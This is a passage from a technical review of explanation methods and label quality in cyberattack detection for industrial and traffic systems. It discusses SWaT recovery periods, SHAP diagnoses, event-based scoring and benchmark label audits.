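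Localisation accuracy can also conflict with faithfulness. For the late AIT504 alarm, a ranking by raw error that put the reacting components first would describe the alarm accurately but score badly on localisation. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier explanation method, KEC, whose developers measured on SWaT how well it preserved the behaviour of the model it explained. Researchers could therefore test localisation and faithfulness on the same alarms to learn whether a wrong answer came from the explanation or the detector.

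These benchmarks exclude false alarms. Avdalović and colleagues removed them before scoring, and the other SWaT comparisons also scored only attacks, because a false alarm has no manipulated component to find. An engineer investigating an alarm has no list of attacks to check the attribution against, and must first decide whether the detector was wrong.

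## A case study of traffic signals: were the labels wrong or the model?

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Cyberattack Identification from Traffic Flows*, presented at a workshop of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025, Zhou, Jacquet and colleagues investigated the errors of a detector for hacked traffic lights. They used attribution plots to trace some errors to misleading labels and others to the model. These causes need different repairs, so it matters whether the plots could be used to distinguish them.

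### The attack and the detector

Transport agencies often have no access to the network data of their signal controllers, so the researchers investigated whether traffic flow alone can reveal an attack. *Machine Learning for Cyber-Attack Identification from Traffic Flows* (2025), a companion paper by the same group, describes the set-up in more detail. The researchers modelled the traffic of Daytona Beach, Florida, in the SUMO simulator. Each traffic light had its own virtual computer, which they could attack with Metasploit, a common hacking toolkit. For one hour they turned the lights at the city's busiest intersection all green or all red at random and recorded traffic statistics every 10 seconds. They also ran a simulation with no attack.

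Each record has 23 features, the same as the number of measures that SUMO's *Lanearea Detectors (E2)* page lists for a lane sensor, a simulated camera that covers a stretch of road. The page's measures include the number of vehicles, their average speed, the length of any jams and the time vehicles spent stationary. The researchers removed each record's start and end times because the model could have used them to infer when the attacks happened.

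The detector is a convolutional neural network, trained on windows labelled 1 for normal and 0 for compromised. It processes each window as a greyscale image, with one row per record and one column per feature. Two convolutional layers, with 64 and 128 filters, detect patterns in blocks of 3 by 3 numbers. After each of these layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block. A layer of 64 neurons combines the results, and the network outputs a single score between 0 and 1.

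| Window | Input size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 9 × 23 | 75.21% |
| 10 seconds | 18 × 23 | 81.48% |
| 20 seconds | 36 × 23 | 78.41% |

The best of the simpler models, a random forest, reached 75.7%. Giving the network the mean and standard deviation of normal traffic as extra input did not help. (The companion paper's abstract credits the best model with 85%, but the highest figure in its text is 81.48%.)

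The researchers think five seconds gives the network too little context, but there may be another reason. SUMO writes one line per lane sensor per recording period, so with a 10-second period, the 18 rows for "10 seconds" look like readings from 18 sensors at one moment. The nine rows of the "5-second" window would then come from half of the sensors, and the network would have done worse because it saw only part of the intersection.

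### The two diagnoses

Zhou and colleagues describe two attribution methods, occlusion and LIME, for finding the features that matter most. Congestion ranked highest. The companion paper reports the effect of removing one feature at a time from four simpler models. Accuracy tended to fall most without the longest stop or the total jam length, although the random forest relied more on average occupancy and average stopping time.

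To explain individual errors, however, they switched to SHAP, which they had not described. They show two examples, each with plots of the raw traffic and the SHAP values side by side.

In one example, a window was labeled "normal", but the network classified it as compromised. The traffic was congested, and the congestion features accounted for this classification. Zhou and colleagues inferred that the traffic was still recovering from a disruption, which would mean that the network had correctly detected abnormal traffic and the label was wrong.

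The other example is a missed detection. The signals were compromised, but there was little traffic and no congestion feature stood out in the SHAP plot. Here they blamed the model, inferring that it depends on congestion and so misses an attack that causes none.

### From the plot to the cause

Both diagnoses involve using the SHAP plot to infer what the network responded to, and then using that to infer what was happening on the road.

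SHAP is at least designed for the first step, but the paper does not give the settings it used, including the background data. This matters most for the missed detection. A short jam could look like a strong reason for the answer "normal" when compared with background data full of long jams, but would get a score near zero when compared with quiet traffic. Whether any feature "stands out" therefore depends partly on the background data.

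The second step needs information that SHAP plots don't contain. A queue left over from an attack and a queue caused by a road closure could give the same 23 readings in every row, and would then have the same SHAP values. The paper mentions "a major event or partial road closure" as an explanation, but the researchers simulated neither.

SHAP also does not use the label of the window it explains, so it cannot show directly that the label is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested a related use of attributions in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They trained an image classifier with 10% of its labels flipped and compared its attributions for the mislabelled pictures with those from a model trained on the correct labels. The two sets looked much alike for every method they tried, including LIME and SHAP.

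The raw traffic plot would probably have been enough to reveal the recovery period, provided that it marked the end of the attack. An engineer would have seen the label change to "normal" while the queue was still there. This delay follows from SUMO's definitions. The longest stop counts a vehicle's whole time on the sensor, so a car that has waited ten minutes at a red light still contributes 600 seconds to the first record after the attack, and the value stays high until the car drives off. SUMO also offers a version that counts only from the start of each recording period, so its value cannot exceed 10 seconds here. Both versions are among the 23 measures.

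SHAP adds evidence that the network reacted to the congestion and not to something else in the same window. That could help an engineer choose a repair. For instance, if the longest stop accounts for most of the false alarms, removing that feature might be a better first attempt than relabelling the data.

Whether the label was wrong is also debatable. Once the attack is over, the signals are no longer compromised, so "normal" is the right label if the detector is meant to find hacked signals, and wrong only if it is meant to find abnormal traffic. Relabelling the recovery period as compromised would train the network to raise alarms about signals that are working again.

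Neither paper says how long recording continued after an attack, so it is also unclear whether any normal windows show traffic recovering from one. The companion paper describes four types of attack and a control run without an attack. If all the normal windows came from the control run, none of them could show recovery. However, the researchers removed the time columns because these were too closely tied to the attack periods, which suggests that labels changed within a run.

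The light-traffic diagnosis does not by itself explain why congestion was missing, because even one car held at an all-red junction should record a long stop. The lights may have been green, or there may have been no cars at all. The attack may also have only just begun, in which case congestion would have needed more time to appear rather than more traffic.

Blaming the model may be unfair as well. If an all-green junction with three cars looks the same whether or not somebody has hacked it, no model can detect the hack from traffic flow. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in recorded control traffic from power substations. A detector given only the structure and timing of messages caught 87% to 98% of attacks that changed these, but only 11% to 35% of attacks that altered the values inside the messages.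 If so, the traffic-light model would need another input, such as the state of the signals. The companion paper recommends combining traffic data with direct monitoring of the hardware or network.

### What the 19% error rate leaves out

The overall error of about 19% is the share of all windows that the network got wrong, including false alarms. Zhou and colleagues instead treat it as the share of compromised signals that the network missed.

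Their precision and recall figures allow a better estimate, although it takes some detective work to see which class they describe. scikit-learn's *recall_score* page, part of the documentation for a widely used Python library, explains that recall averaged over the classes in proportion to their size equals accuracy. The results for the 5-second and 20-second windows look like averages of this kind. Those for the 10-second window seem to describe a single class, so they are not comparable with the others. If that class makes up a share p of the test windows, and A, P and R are the accuracy, precision and recall, then

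p = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

This gives a share of about 73%, and an error rate of about 46% on the other class. By default, scikit-learn reports the class labelled 1, which here means normal traffic. For every 1,000 test windows, the results would then be roughly these:

| | Compromised | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as compromised | 146 | 61 (false alarms) |
| Classified as normal | 124 (missed detections) | 669 |

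On this reading, the network missed nearly half of the compromised windows. If the figures describe the compromised class instead, it missed about 8% of the compromised windows and raised false alarms on nearly half of the normal ones. The first reading seems more likely because attacks were rare in the data, but the paper doesn't make clear which is correct. Either way, a program that always gave the more common answer would be right about 73% of the time, so the network's accuracy of 81.48% is a modest improvement.

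The paper also doesn't count how many errors had each cause. Two examples show that a cause is possible, but recovering traffic could account for most of the false alarms or only a few.

Evidence from image recognition makes the label hypothesis plausible but does not establish it. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used 50,000 pictures that people had relabelled from scratch. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the pictures, 28% of those that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. A model's errors are therefore a good place to look for bad labels, but 72% of the single classifier's errors were on correctly labelled pictures.

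### How the test data were separated from the training data

The researchers used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but they don't say whether they divided it at random or by time. With a random division, a test window could come ten seconds after a training window, with the same cars in the same queue. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, describes this as a recurring weakness in the field. Hoque and colleagues measured the effect on their own detector. Its F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.96 with shuffled data and 0.88 when they trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones.

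The companion paper lists rescaling the features before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test windows may have influenced the scale. *ST-GAT* (2026) calls this pre-split contamination and cites experiments in which it inflated accuracy. The researchers also used SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of a rare class by blending real ones. If they applied it before the split, some test windows could be blends of training windows.

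A random division would also complicate the recovery diagnosis. Recovery windows labelled "normal" would appear in the training data too, where they would train the network to treat some congestion as normal. It would then probably miss more detections during attacks. In the test data, the same labels make a reasonable answer count as a false alarm. The paper's example shows only this effect on scoring. Finding out whether the labels also harmed training would require retraining the network.

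### An experiment that could confirm the diagnoses

The study supports the plausible hypothesis that some false alarms come from recovering traffic and some missed detections from attacks in light traffic. The researchers could check this most easily without attributions. The simulation log records when each attack ended, so they could plot the false alarm rate against the time since then. If the recovery diagnosis is right, the rate should be high at first and fall as the queue clears. They could also plot missed detections against the number of vehicles, separating all-red from all-green periods and leaving out the first minutes of each attack.

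Confirming that the labels are at fault would require blind relabelling. Traffic engineers would see the raw traffic before and after each window, but not the old label, the network's output or the SHAP values. They would judge whether the traffic is disturbed and whether the signals are compromised at that moment. Because the traffic is simulated, the researchers could also check the first judgement objectively by repeating each run with the same vehicles but no attack. They would count the traffic as recovered once the two runs differ by no more than ordinary variation.

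Relabeling only the windows that the network got wrong would be a mistake. With two classes, every changed label would turn an error into a success, so accuracy could only rise. If engineers reviewed the 185 errors in the table above and changed 60 labels, accuracy would rise from 81.5% to 87.5%. But if another 40 labels were wrong among the 815 windows where network and label agreed, the true figure would be 83.5%. The US medical regulator, the FDA, warns against the same practice in its guidance on diagnostic tests. It says that a reliable estimate requires rechecking at least some of the cases where the results agreed.

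The engineers' reliability also needs testing. Guo mixed pictures with known answers into a blind relabelling task and found that the single annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but never rejected a correct one. Here, windows from long before an attack, or from the middle of one, could be the items with known answers.

The next step is to train one network on the old labels and another on the new ones, and to score both on both sets of labels. The comparison should use whole simulation runs held out from training, with all rescaling and SMOTE confined to the training runs. If the original network scores better on the new labels than on the old ones, the old labels had distorted its score. If the retrained network catches more of the windows recorded during attacks, whose labels stay the same, the old labels had also impaired the original network's training. A third network, trained after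 removing an equal number of randomly chosen normal windows, would show whether having fewer normal examples is enough to explain the gain.

Engelstad, Darr and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems*, show why these comparisons must be separate. In their simulated rocket propulsion system, a valve might stick open for 1.3 seconds and leave the pressures abnormal for the rest of the run. When they relabelled such periods and retrained their network, its F1 score rose from 0.710 to 0.831. But they used a statistical detector to choose the new labels and changed the labels of the test data too, so part of the improvement could mean only that the new labels were easier to predict.

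The researchers could test the light-traffic diagnosis by repeating one attack at several traffic volumes and training a second network that also takes the state of the signals as input. If only the second network detects the attacks in light traffic, the original lacked information, and a larger model of the same kind would probably not help.

Testing whether the SHAP plots were useful would require a separate experiment, in which analysts diagnose errors whose causes the experimenters know, including some that the paper does not cover, such as a road closure or a broken sensor. One group would see the raw traffic and the network's outputs, and another would see the SHAP plots as well. A third group could see SHAP plots from other windows, to test whether any plot at all makes analysts more confident. The experimenters would compare how often each group named the right cause, how long it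 took and how sure it was when wrong. If the group without SHAP plots did just as well as the group with the correct ones, the raw traffic plot would be enough for diagnosis.

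## Labels at the start and end of an abnormal event

On 29 December 2015, the SWaT experimenters switched off the pump that draws water out of the plant's first tank and forged the tank's level reading at 700 mm. They stopped after 12 minutes, but according to Goh and colleagues, the readings took nearly two hours to settle. The labels follow the experimenters' log, so they mark only the 12 minutes as an attack and the disturbed period afterward, roughly nine times as long, as normal.

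The forgery made the mismatch worse because it held the level reading at 700 mm. The surplus water could appear in that reading only after the forgery stopped, when the label went back to normal.

Transitional data are data recorded while a system is entering an abnormal state or recovering from one. A binary label suits them poorly because it could record any of three things: whether an attacker is acting, whether the process is physically disturbed, or whether an operator needs to do something. All three have the same answer in the middle of a typical attack, but the answers differ near its start and end. The table shows this for a tank whose pump an intruder has stopped, and for two other cases.

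| Situation | Attacker acting? | Process disturbed? | Operator needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump just stopped, level still in its usual range | Yes | Not visibly | Yes |
| Pump still off, level too high | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack over, level on its way back down | No | Yes | Perhaps, to watch the level |
| Attack with no physical effect | Yes | No | Yes |
| Planned draining of the tank | No | Yes | No |

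Some attacks in SWaT have no physical effect. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) lists five, which would account for the difference between the 41 attacks on iTrust's page and the 36 that Goh and colleagues report. A detector that reads only sensors and actuators may receive no evidence of those five, so missing them is hardly a fault of the model.

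### A worked example

Suppose a test record has 1,000 windows. An attack is under way in 300. The plant is recovering in another 60, which are labeled normal, and has settled in the remaining 640.

Detector A flags every window in which the plant is physically disturbed, namely all 300 attack windows and all 60 recovery windows. Measured against the labels, its precision is 300/360, or 83%, with 60 false alarms. If it is meant to find physical disturbances, those 60 alarms are correct and the labels are wrong.

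Detector B is a classifier trained on labels of this kind, and it has learned to classify data that look like recovery as normal. An overfull tank looks much the same during an attack as it does just after one, so B also classifies 60 of the attack windows as normal. Its recall is 240/300, or 80%.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 83% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 80% |
| F1 score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
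| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Share of physically disturbed windows flagged | 100% | 67% |

Each detector makes 60 errors on the given labels, so the detectors have the same accuracy and nearly the same F1 score. A designer worried about false alarms would probably choose B, which misses a fifth of the attack windows.

A detector that trains on normal data alone can't learn the wrong label in this way, but recovery data can still distort its threshold. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) describes this problem in SWaT, where designers set thresholds too high because alarms on recovery readings count as false positives. Suppose the threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the errors on data labelled normal, and 1% of those data are recovery readings with larger errors than all the rest. The threshold is then the median recovery error, so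 an attack has to disturb the plant more than a typical recovery does to set off the alarm.

Labels at the start of an attack can also lower a detector's recall. If the first 40 of the 300 attack windows show nothing unusual yet, detector A cannot flag them, and its recall drops to 260/300, or 87%, though no model could do better from the same readings. Koistinen and colleagues argue that the F1 score is misleading because it penalises a detector for missing early stages that barely affect the plant. In their tests on SWaT, an attack on the analyser AIT202 set off the alarm at once, while one on the level sensor LIT301 set it off only after about 38 minutes. A slow detector can also cause a long delay, so the delay alone doesn't show whether the plant or the detector was slow.

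### How SWaT and WADI mark their attacks

Goh and colleagues call the labelling of SWaT straightforward because they had a log of every attack. The labels are mostly reliable as a record of what the attackers did, but much less so as a record of the plant's condition. The researchers let the plant settle before some attacks but launched others in series, each lasting ten minutes, with ten-minute gaps between them. The effects of attacks on flow rates wore off fairly quickly, but after a stronger attack, the plant could still have been disturbed when the next one began. Readings labelled as the second attack would then include effects of the first.

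Other researchers have noticed the slow recoveries. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) plots an attack that forced open the inlet valve of the first tank. The tank's level normally peaks at about 800 mm, but it stayed above that for a while after the attack label ended. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) shows the same tank taking a long time to return to its normal cycle after attack 30, which was meant to empty it.

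The log also has some clear mistakes. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection* found that some effects begin a few seconds before the labelled start. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* found one labelled event whose start and end match nothing in the official list of attacks, and another whose listed target matches none of the recorded channels. Such mistakes could lower the score of a detector or attribution method that was correct.

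SWaT's normal data also contain a transition. The experimenters emptied every tank before they began recording. Goh and colleagues report that the first tank took about five hours to fill and reach its working state, and the tanks in the third and fourth stages took about six. iTrust cut the first 30 minutes from the later version of the data, which still includes most of this start-up. A model trained on this start-up data learns to treat a nearly empty tank as normal, which may be harmless or may help hide an attack that drains a tank.

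Removing unstable periods, as iTrust did for WADI, gives cleaner training data, but a deployed detector would have to handle such periods. Data recorded without attacks can still come from a plant with a fault. iTrust describes a 100-hour run of both plants in December 2023 as clean, meaning that nobody attacked them, but the operators held the flow to one of WADI's consumer tanks at zero during the run to avoid triggering a faulty sensor.

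Labels also differ in meaning between datasets. Wolsing compares SWaT with Morris-Gas, a set of network messages from a miniature gas pipeline. Each message in Morris-Gas has its own label, and a detector is expected to flag exactly the malicious ones. In SWaT, where one attack can last for hours, a detector arguably only needs to raise an alarm at some point during the attack. The same precision would therefore mean different things on the two datasets.

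### Audits of other benchmark datasets

Doubtful labels are also common in data from outside water plants. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular test series from Yahoo, the software company Numenta, NASA and others, and found apparent labelling errors in every collection. In one Yahoo series, only part of a flat stretch is labelled as an anomaly. A detector that flags the rest is scored as raising a false alarm, although the signal has not changed. In another series, only one of two almost identical dropouts is labelled as an anomaly.

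The example closest to transitional data is a Yahoo series that repeats the same cycle about 50 times and then changes dramatically. The labels then flip rapidly between anomalous and normal as the signal passes through ordinary values. Wu and Keogh compare this to a car tumbling down a highway after a crash, which isn't driving normally even when it is briefly upright. They propose one continuous label instead. They also note that many detectors process data in stretches and may place the alarm at the beginning, middle or end of one, so a correct alarm can fall just outside a very precise label.

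Wu and Keogh judged these labels mostly by looking at the signals, and concede that the datasets' creators may have had other information. Such information matters more for a plant than for a single series, because a level reading that looks normal may be wrong given the state of a pump. Still, it is hard to see how it would justify the labels on two identical dropouts in one series. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a new detector, notes similar problems in other benchmarks, including labelled anomalies that nobody could distinguish from normal patterns. It uses TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark whose creators corrected such inconsistencies.

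Network traffic datasets have had the most thorough audits. CIC-IDS2017 is a widely used dataset of simulated attacks on a computer network, divided into flows, each of which summarises one exchange between two machines. According to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), Engelen and colleagues found systematic errors in how the creators had built and labelled the flows, and released a corrected version. Lanvin and colleagues then showed that such errors substantially change detectors' measured performance. The 2026 study also removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from the corrected version. That left about 1.7 million flows, but only 104 from web attacks, with 32 of them in each test set. One wrong label among those 32 can move the recall for web attacks by three percentage points.

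One source of these errors is the same as in SWaT. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) explains that researchers commonly label traffic by the time of the attack and the addresses of attacker and victim, so an ordinary exchange between the two machines during the attack would also get the attack label. The survey also found datasets whose timestamps disagree with their documentation. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) notes that the problem isn't specific to CIC-IDS2017 and cites a review that collects published figures on duplicated data and inconsistent labels for two other common datasets, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT.

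Correcting labels doesn't necessarily improve a detector's score. *VulValidate* (2026) audited datasets that label functions of computer code as vulnerable or safe, and compared five detectors on two of the datasets. When the original models were scored on corrected test labels, F1 fell for every detector on both datasets. Retraining on corrected labels then raised F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset, but F1 was still lower than with the original models and labels for all five detectors on one dataset and four on the other.

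In the worked example, if an auditor relabels the 60 recovery windows as disturbed, detector B's recall falls from 80% to 67%, because B had reproduced the labelling errors and these had been scored as correct. Detector A's precision rises from 83% to 100%. A change in score after relabelling therefore depends partly on how well the model had learned the original errors.

### Windows that straddle the edge of an attack

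Some false alarms after an attack come from how researchers cut the data into windows rather than from slow physical recovery. Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested this directly on SWaT. They gave each 10-second window the label of its last second and moved the window forward one second at a time. After an attack ends, the next nine windows are labelled normal but still contain seconds from the attack. Windows of 50 readings would produce 49 such windows.

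Franco de la Peña and colleagues used ShaTS to score each second of their classifier's window as a group. Of the 21 attacks the classifier detected, nine had a beginning or an end in the test data. At the start of an attack, ShaTS attributed the alarm mostly to the latest seconds. In the paper's detailed example, the end of attack 1, the classifier kept signalling an anomaly until the window contained no attack seconds, and in the last window it flagged, only the oldest second contributed significantly. Ordinary SHAP, with its scores summed for each second afterwards, showed the change less clearly.

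These last alarms count as false under the labels, but the attribution gives a good reason to think otherwise, because it shows that the evidence came from seconds when the attack was still going on. An engineer who also knows when the attack ended can recognise that such an alarm comes from attack data left in the window, and need not change the model. The simplest fix is to label a window as an attack if any second in it belongs to one. Alarms could then continue for nine seconds after an attack without counting as false, which few operators would mind.

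The example also hints at how labels can do harm in training. Attack 1 forced open the inlet valve of the first tank, and it appears to be the attack after which Wolsing saw the level stay too high. Yet the alarm stopped as soon as the labelled attack had left the window. The classifier may have learned from its training labels that an overfull tank is normal once the attack is over, much as detector B did. Alternatively, it may have been reacting to a high level combined with water still coming in, a combination that ends when the valve closes. ShaTS gave the most credit during this attack to the level sensor and the next most to the inflow meter, which fits this second explanation. Retraining the classifier with the recovery period relabelled would show which explanation is right.

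### Leaving out a margin

The easiest way to handle physical recovery is to ignore the data around each event. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection* set its thresholds and measured false positives only on data recorded at least 600 seconds after one attack and at least 100 seconds before the next. For 36 attacks, this removes at most 25,200 seconds, about 6% of the record from the attack days. It also completely removes every ten-minute gap between attacks.

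A ten-minute margin is far too short for the recovery that took nearly two hours. But a two-hour margin after every attack would cover up to 58% of the record, depending on how much the margins overlap, and leave little normal operation for counting false alarms. Recovery times vary so much between attacks that any fixed margin will be too long for some and too short for others.

A margin can also hide real failures. In the worked example, leaving out the 60 recovery windows raises detector A's precision to 100%. Suppose the recovery had failed in ten of those windows because the pump did not restart and the tank kept filling. A detector that caught this would get the same score as one that missed it. A second attack during the margin would also go uncounted, as would an hour of useless alarms that plant operators would have to deal with. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting the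 alarms inside the margin separately.

*Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* is more lenient and counts an alarm up to 15 minutes after an attack ends as a detection, on the grounds that attacks on physical systems have lasting effects. SWaT's shortest attack lasted two minutes, so this tolerance extends the period in which an alarm counts from two minutes to 17. A detector that raised one random alarm an hour on average would have about a 3% chance of raising one within the two-minute window and about a 25% chance within the 17-minute window. Some attacks followed each other at ten-minute intervals, so an alarm caused by one could also count as a detection of the one before.

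### Recovery as a class of its own, or a matter of degree

A third label, "recovering", keeps the data and lets researchers report each phase separately. They would report that Detector A flagged 300 attack windows and 60 recovery windows, and raised no false alarms in the settled plant. Deciding when recovery ends is difficult because the attack log doesn't record it.

Engelstad and colleagues automated a similar decision for their simulated rocket propulsion system. They measured how far a stretch of readings lay from the normal runs, using a distance that accounts for how readings at different moments vary together. A stretch that extends forward from a given moment becomes abnormal before the event starts, and a stretch that extends back remains abnormal after it ends. They took the smaller of the two distances at each moment, so a moment counted as anomalous only if both stretches were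 abnormal. After they relabelled and retrained with 15,000 simulated runs, recall rose from 0.665 to 0.820 and precision from 0.850 to 0.879. They think the main effect came from extending the anomalies.

A detector helped to produce the labels behind these scores, and the method has two further limitations. First, it cannot label anomalies that the detector fails to detect. About 40% of the simulated leaks in two classes were undetectable at first, so the researchers adjusted the simulation to make leaks large enough to find. This made the labels cleaner but removed the small leaks that an operator might most want help with. Second, different faults can look alike once they are over. A valve that had stuck open and one that had leaked left similar traces, so Engelstad and colleagues adjusted the scoring to accept either answer after the failure. A model may be able to recognise that a system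 is recovering without being able to identify the fault it is recovering from.

Graded labels replace the extra class with a number, such as 1 for fully disturbed, 0 for settled and something between them for recovery. If each recovery window has a grade g, and an alarm earns credit equal to the grade, detector A's precision is

(300 + 60g) / 360

This gives 83% for g = 0, 92% for g = 0.5 and 100% for g = 1. A graded label suits a tank that drains gradually better than a sudden switch from normal to abnormal does, and an engineer could calculate the grade from how far the level is outside its normal range. But somebody has to choose the scale, and here that choice can change the result by 17 percentage points. Publishing the result for several grades would at least show readers this effect.

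### Scoring by event

Another approach keeps the labels but counts attacks instead of readings, so each attack is either detected or missed, however long it lasted. This prevents long attacks from dominating the score. SWaT's attacks last from two minutes to nine and a half hours, and Koistinen and colleagues found that one attack accounts for over 40% of all the attack readings. An autoencoder in their comparison reached an F1 score of 0.72 while detecting only five of the 41 attacks.

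The two ways of counting gave very different results for their own detector. With the threshold that maximised F1, it scored 0.77 and detected 15 attacks. They then used a rule that raises an alarm when the error suddenly increases, as an attack begins to take effect, and doesn't keep repeating it. With this rule, the detector caught 20 attacks with fewer false alarms, but its F1 score was only 0.03 because most readings during each attack had no alarm.

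When detectors are scored by event, false alarms need to be counted strictly too. A support vector machine in the same comparison detected 33 attacks, more than any other model given the plant's physical readings, but it flagged 86% of the normal data. An alarm can also coincide with an attack by luck. Of the 20 attacks that Koistinen and colleagues' detector detected, only 15 had an explanation that included the attacked component or one directly affected. Attributions are a useful check on whether the detector responded to the attack, though a wrong attribution could also come from an error in the explanation method.

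The labeled start and end of an attack still matter when whole alarms are scored. Under one rule that Wolsing describes, an alarm counts as true if any part of it overlaps an attack, so an hour-long alarm that begins in the last second of the attack is true, but one that begins a second later is false. A related practice, point adjustment, marks every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flagged any of them. One chance alarm during the nine-and-a-half-hour attack would mark about 34,000 readings as detected. *PaAno* leaves point adjustment out of its tests because the practice can inflate scores.

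### Letting a model flag suspect labels

Hundreds of thousands of readings are too many to recheck by hand, so one shortcut is to check only the labels that are improbable according to a trained model. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests this with an image classifier and measures how reliably wrong labels are ranked as more suspicious than correct ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.984 to 0.995 for errors introduced at random and 0.900 to 0.972 for mistakes made by people.

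The gap matters because labelling errors in a plant are not random. Every recovery period gets the same wrong label, so a model can learn the pattern and become confident in it. Detector B agrees with all 60 doubtful recovery labels, so a search based on its confidence would not flag them. It disagrees with the labels of the 60 attack windows it misses, so an engineer who trusted B would relabel those real attack windows as normal. A model that never trained on the labels, such as an autoencoder, would avoid learning these labelling errors.

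A person with other evidence still needs to check the flagged labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) assumes in its tests that every flagged error gets the correct label, but acknowledges that in practice relabelling can miss errors or add new ones. A strong model's disagreement with a label doesn't settle whether the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* also reports an audit of a benchmark of difficult pictures, in which 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on pictures flagged as mislabelled, so an error was about as likely to come from the model as from the label.

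### Why an attribution can't settle the matter

If a tank is still overfull five minutes after an attack, "normal" is the right label if the label records whether an attack is under way, but the wrong one if it records whether the system is in a normal state. The same applies to the leftover queues in *Explainable Machine Learning for Cyberattack Identification from Traffic Flows*. The readings, the model and the attribution are identical under either meaning, so no improvement in the attribution method could settle which meaning to use.

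Even after an engineer has settled what the label means, she needs facts from outside the attribution to tell whether the high level is part of an ordinary recovery or the pump has failed to restart. She can check whether the pump is running and the level is falling, and compare the time since the attack with how long earlier recoveries took.

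## Cases and tests in which explanations were used to find a detector's faults

An imperfect explanation can still lead an engineer to a fault she can repair. Judging whether it did requires knowing what the explanation suggested, what the engineer changed, and whether the change helped on new data.

### Missed web attacks and the labels behind them

*X-WAD* (Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin, August 2026) presents a tool for explaining detectors of malicious requests to a web server. The detectors are two language models, ModernBERT-large and SmolLM2-360M, which Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin trained on requests labelled normal. Each model estimates the probability Pᵢ of every token (a short piece of text) in its context. The anomaly score of a request with N tokens is

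s = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ, with ℓᵢ = −ln Pᵢ

The explanation colours each token by its probability. Like a ranking by reconstruction error, it needs no extra runs of the model, and the average of the token scores is exactly the score that triggers the alarm.

The dataset, SR-BH2020, contains about 525,000 requests labelled normal and 383,000 labelled as attacks. ModernBERT-large missed 24% of the attacks and SmolLM2-360M missed 15%, and tuning the training settings hardly helped.

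Token scores can distinguish two reasons for a missed attack. Suppose a request has 100 tokens, ten of which form the attack, and the detector raises an alarm when the average score exceeds 1. If the attack tokens score 6 each and the others 0.2, the average is only 0.78. The model gave the attack tokens high scores, but the harmless tokens lowered the average, so the scores need to be combined in a better way. If the attack tokens score only 0.1, the model has learned to treat them as normal, and the training data may be at fault.

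Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin found that both models gave low scores to obvious attack text, such as a command in one missed request to print the server's file of user accounts. They searched the requests labelled normal for this and similar strings and concluded that about 13.8% of the dataset was mislabelled. They relabelled those requests as attacks and retrained both models.

| | ModernBERT-large, before | After | SmolLM2-360M, before | After |
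|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 23.96% | 3.02% | 14.82% | 2.12% |
| False alarm rate | 1.68% | 2.29% | 5.05% | 1.10% |
| F1 score | 0.862 | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.988 |

The "after" columns use the new labels for testing as well as training. If the 13.8% refers to the whole dataset, relabelling added about 125,000 attacks to the test set, all containing strings that the researchers had searched for. This could have inflated the retrained models' scores, but it can't explain most of the improvement. The retrained ModernBERT-large missed about 15,300 of about 508,000 attacks. Even if all the missed attacks were among the original 383,000, it would have missed only 4% of those, compared with 24% before.

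The false alarm rates are harder to trust because Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin inspected only a sample of the relabelled requests and acknowledge that some may be harmless. An alarm on a harmless request labelled as an attack now counts as a correct detection. They also did not test the models on traffic from another server, so the improvement may not hold elsewhere.

The method would be harder to apply in a plant. A security analyst can recognise a malicious command by reading it but can rarely recognise an attack from a single sensor reading.

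### A window that was too short

*Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jutte and Odyurt, January 2026) used SHAP to improve a detector of computing faults. The monitored system was a small computer that recognises objects in pictures. A convolutional neural network classified each window of 100 readings of the computer's electrical current as normal, as running with a faulty fan, or as running on an unstable, low voltage. The network classified 83.78% of windows correctly.

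SHAP scores for 100 separate readings would be hard to interpret, so Jutte and Odyurt split the current y(t) into five components:

y(t) = levels + peaks + scale × (slow changes + fast changes)

"Levels" is the average current within each steady stretch. Because there were only five components, the software could compute the Shapley values exactly. To remove a component, it substituted the same component from a training recording made on the same type of processor core.

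The level influenced the network's answers most, and its SHAP values dropped where the network made mistakes. A histogram showed that this was because normal running and the faulty fan produced overlapping levels, and many of the errors fell in the overlap. Jutte and Odyurt reasoned that a longer window would often include several levels and so be less ambiguous. Accuracy rose to 87.9% with 200 readings and 92.3% with 400, which cut the error rate by more than half. The SHAP values for the level also rose and became steadier, as they had expected.

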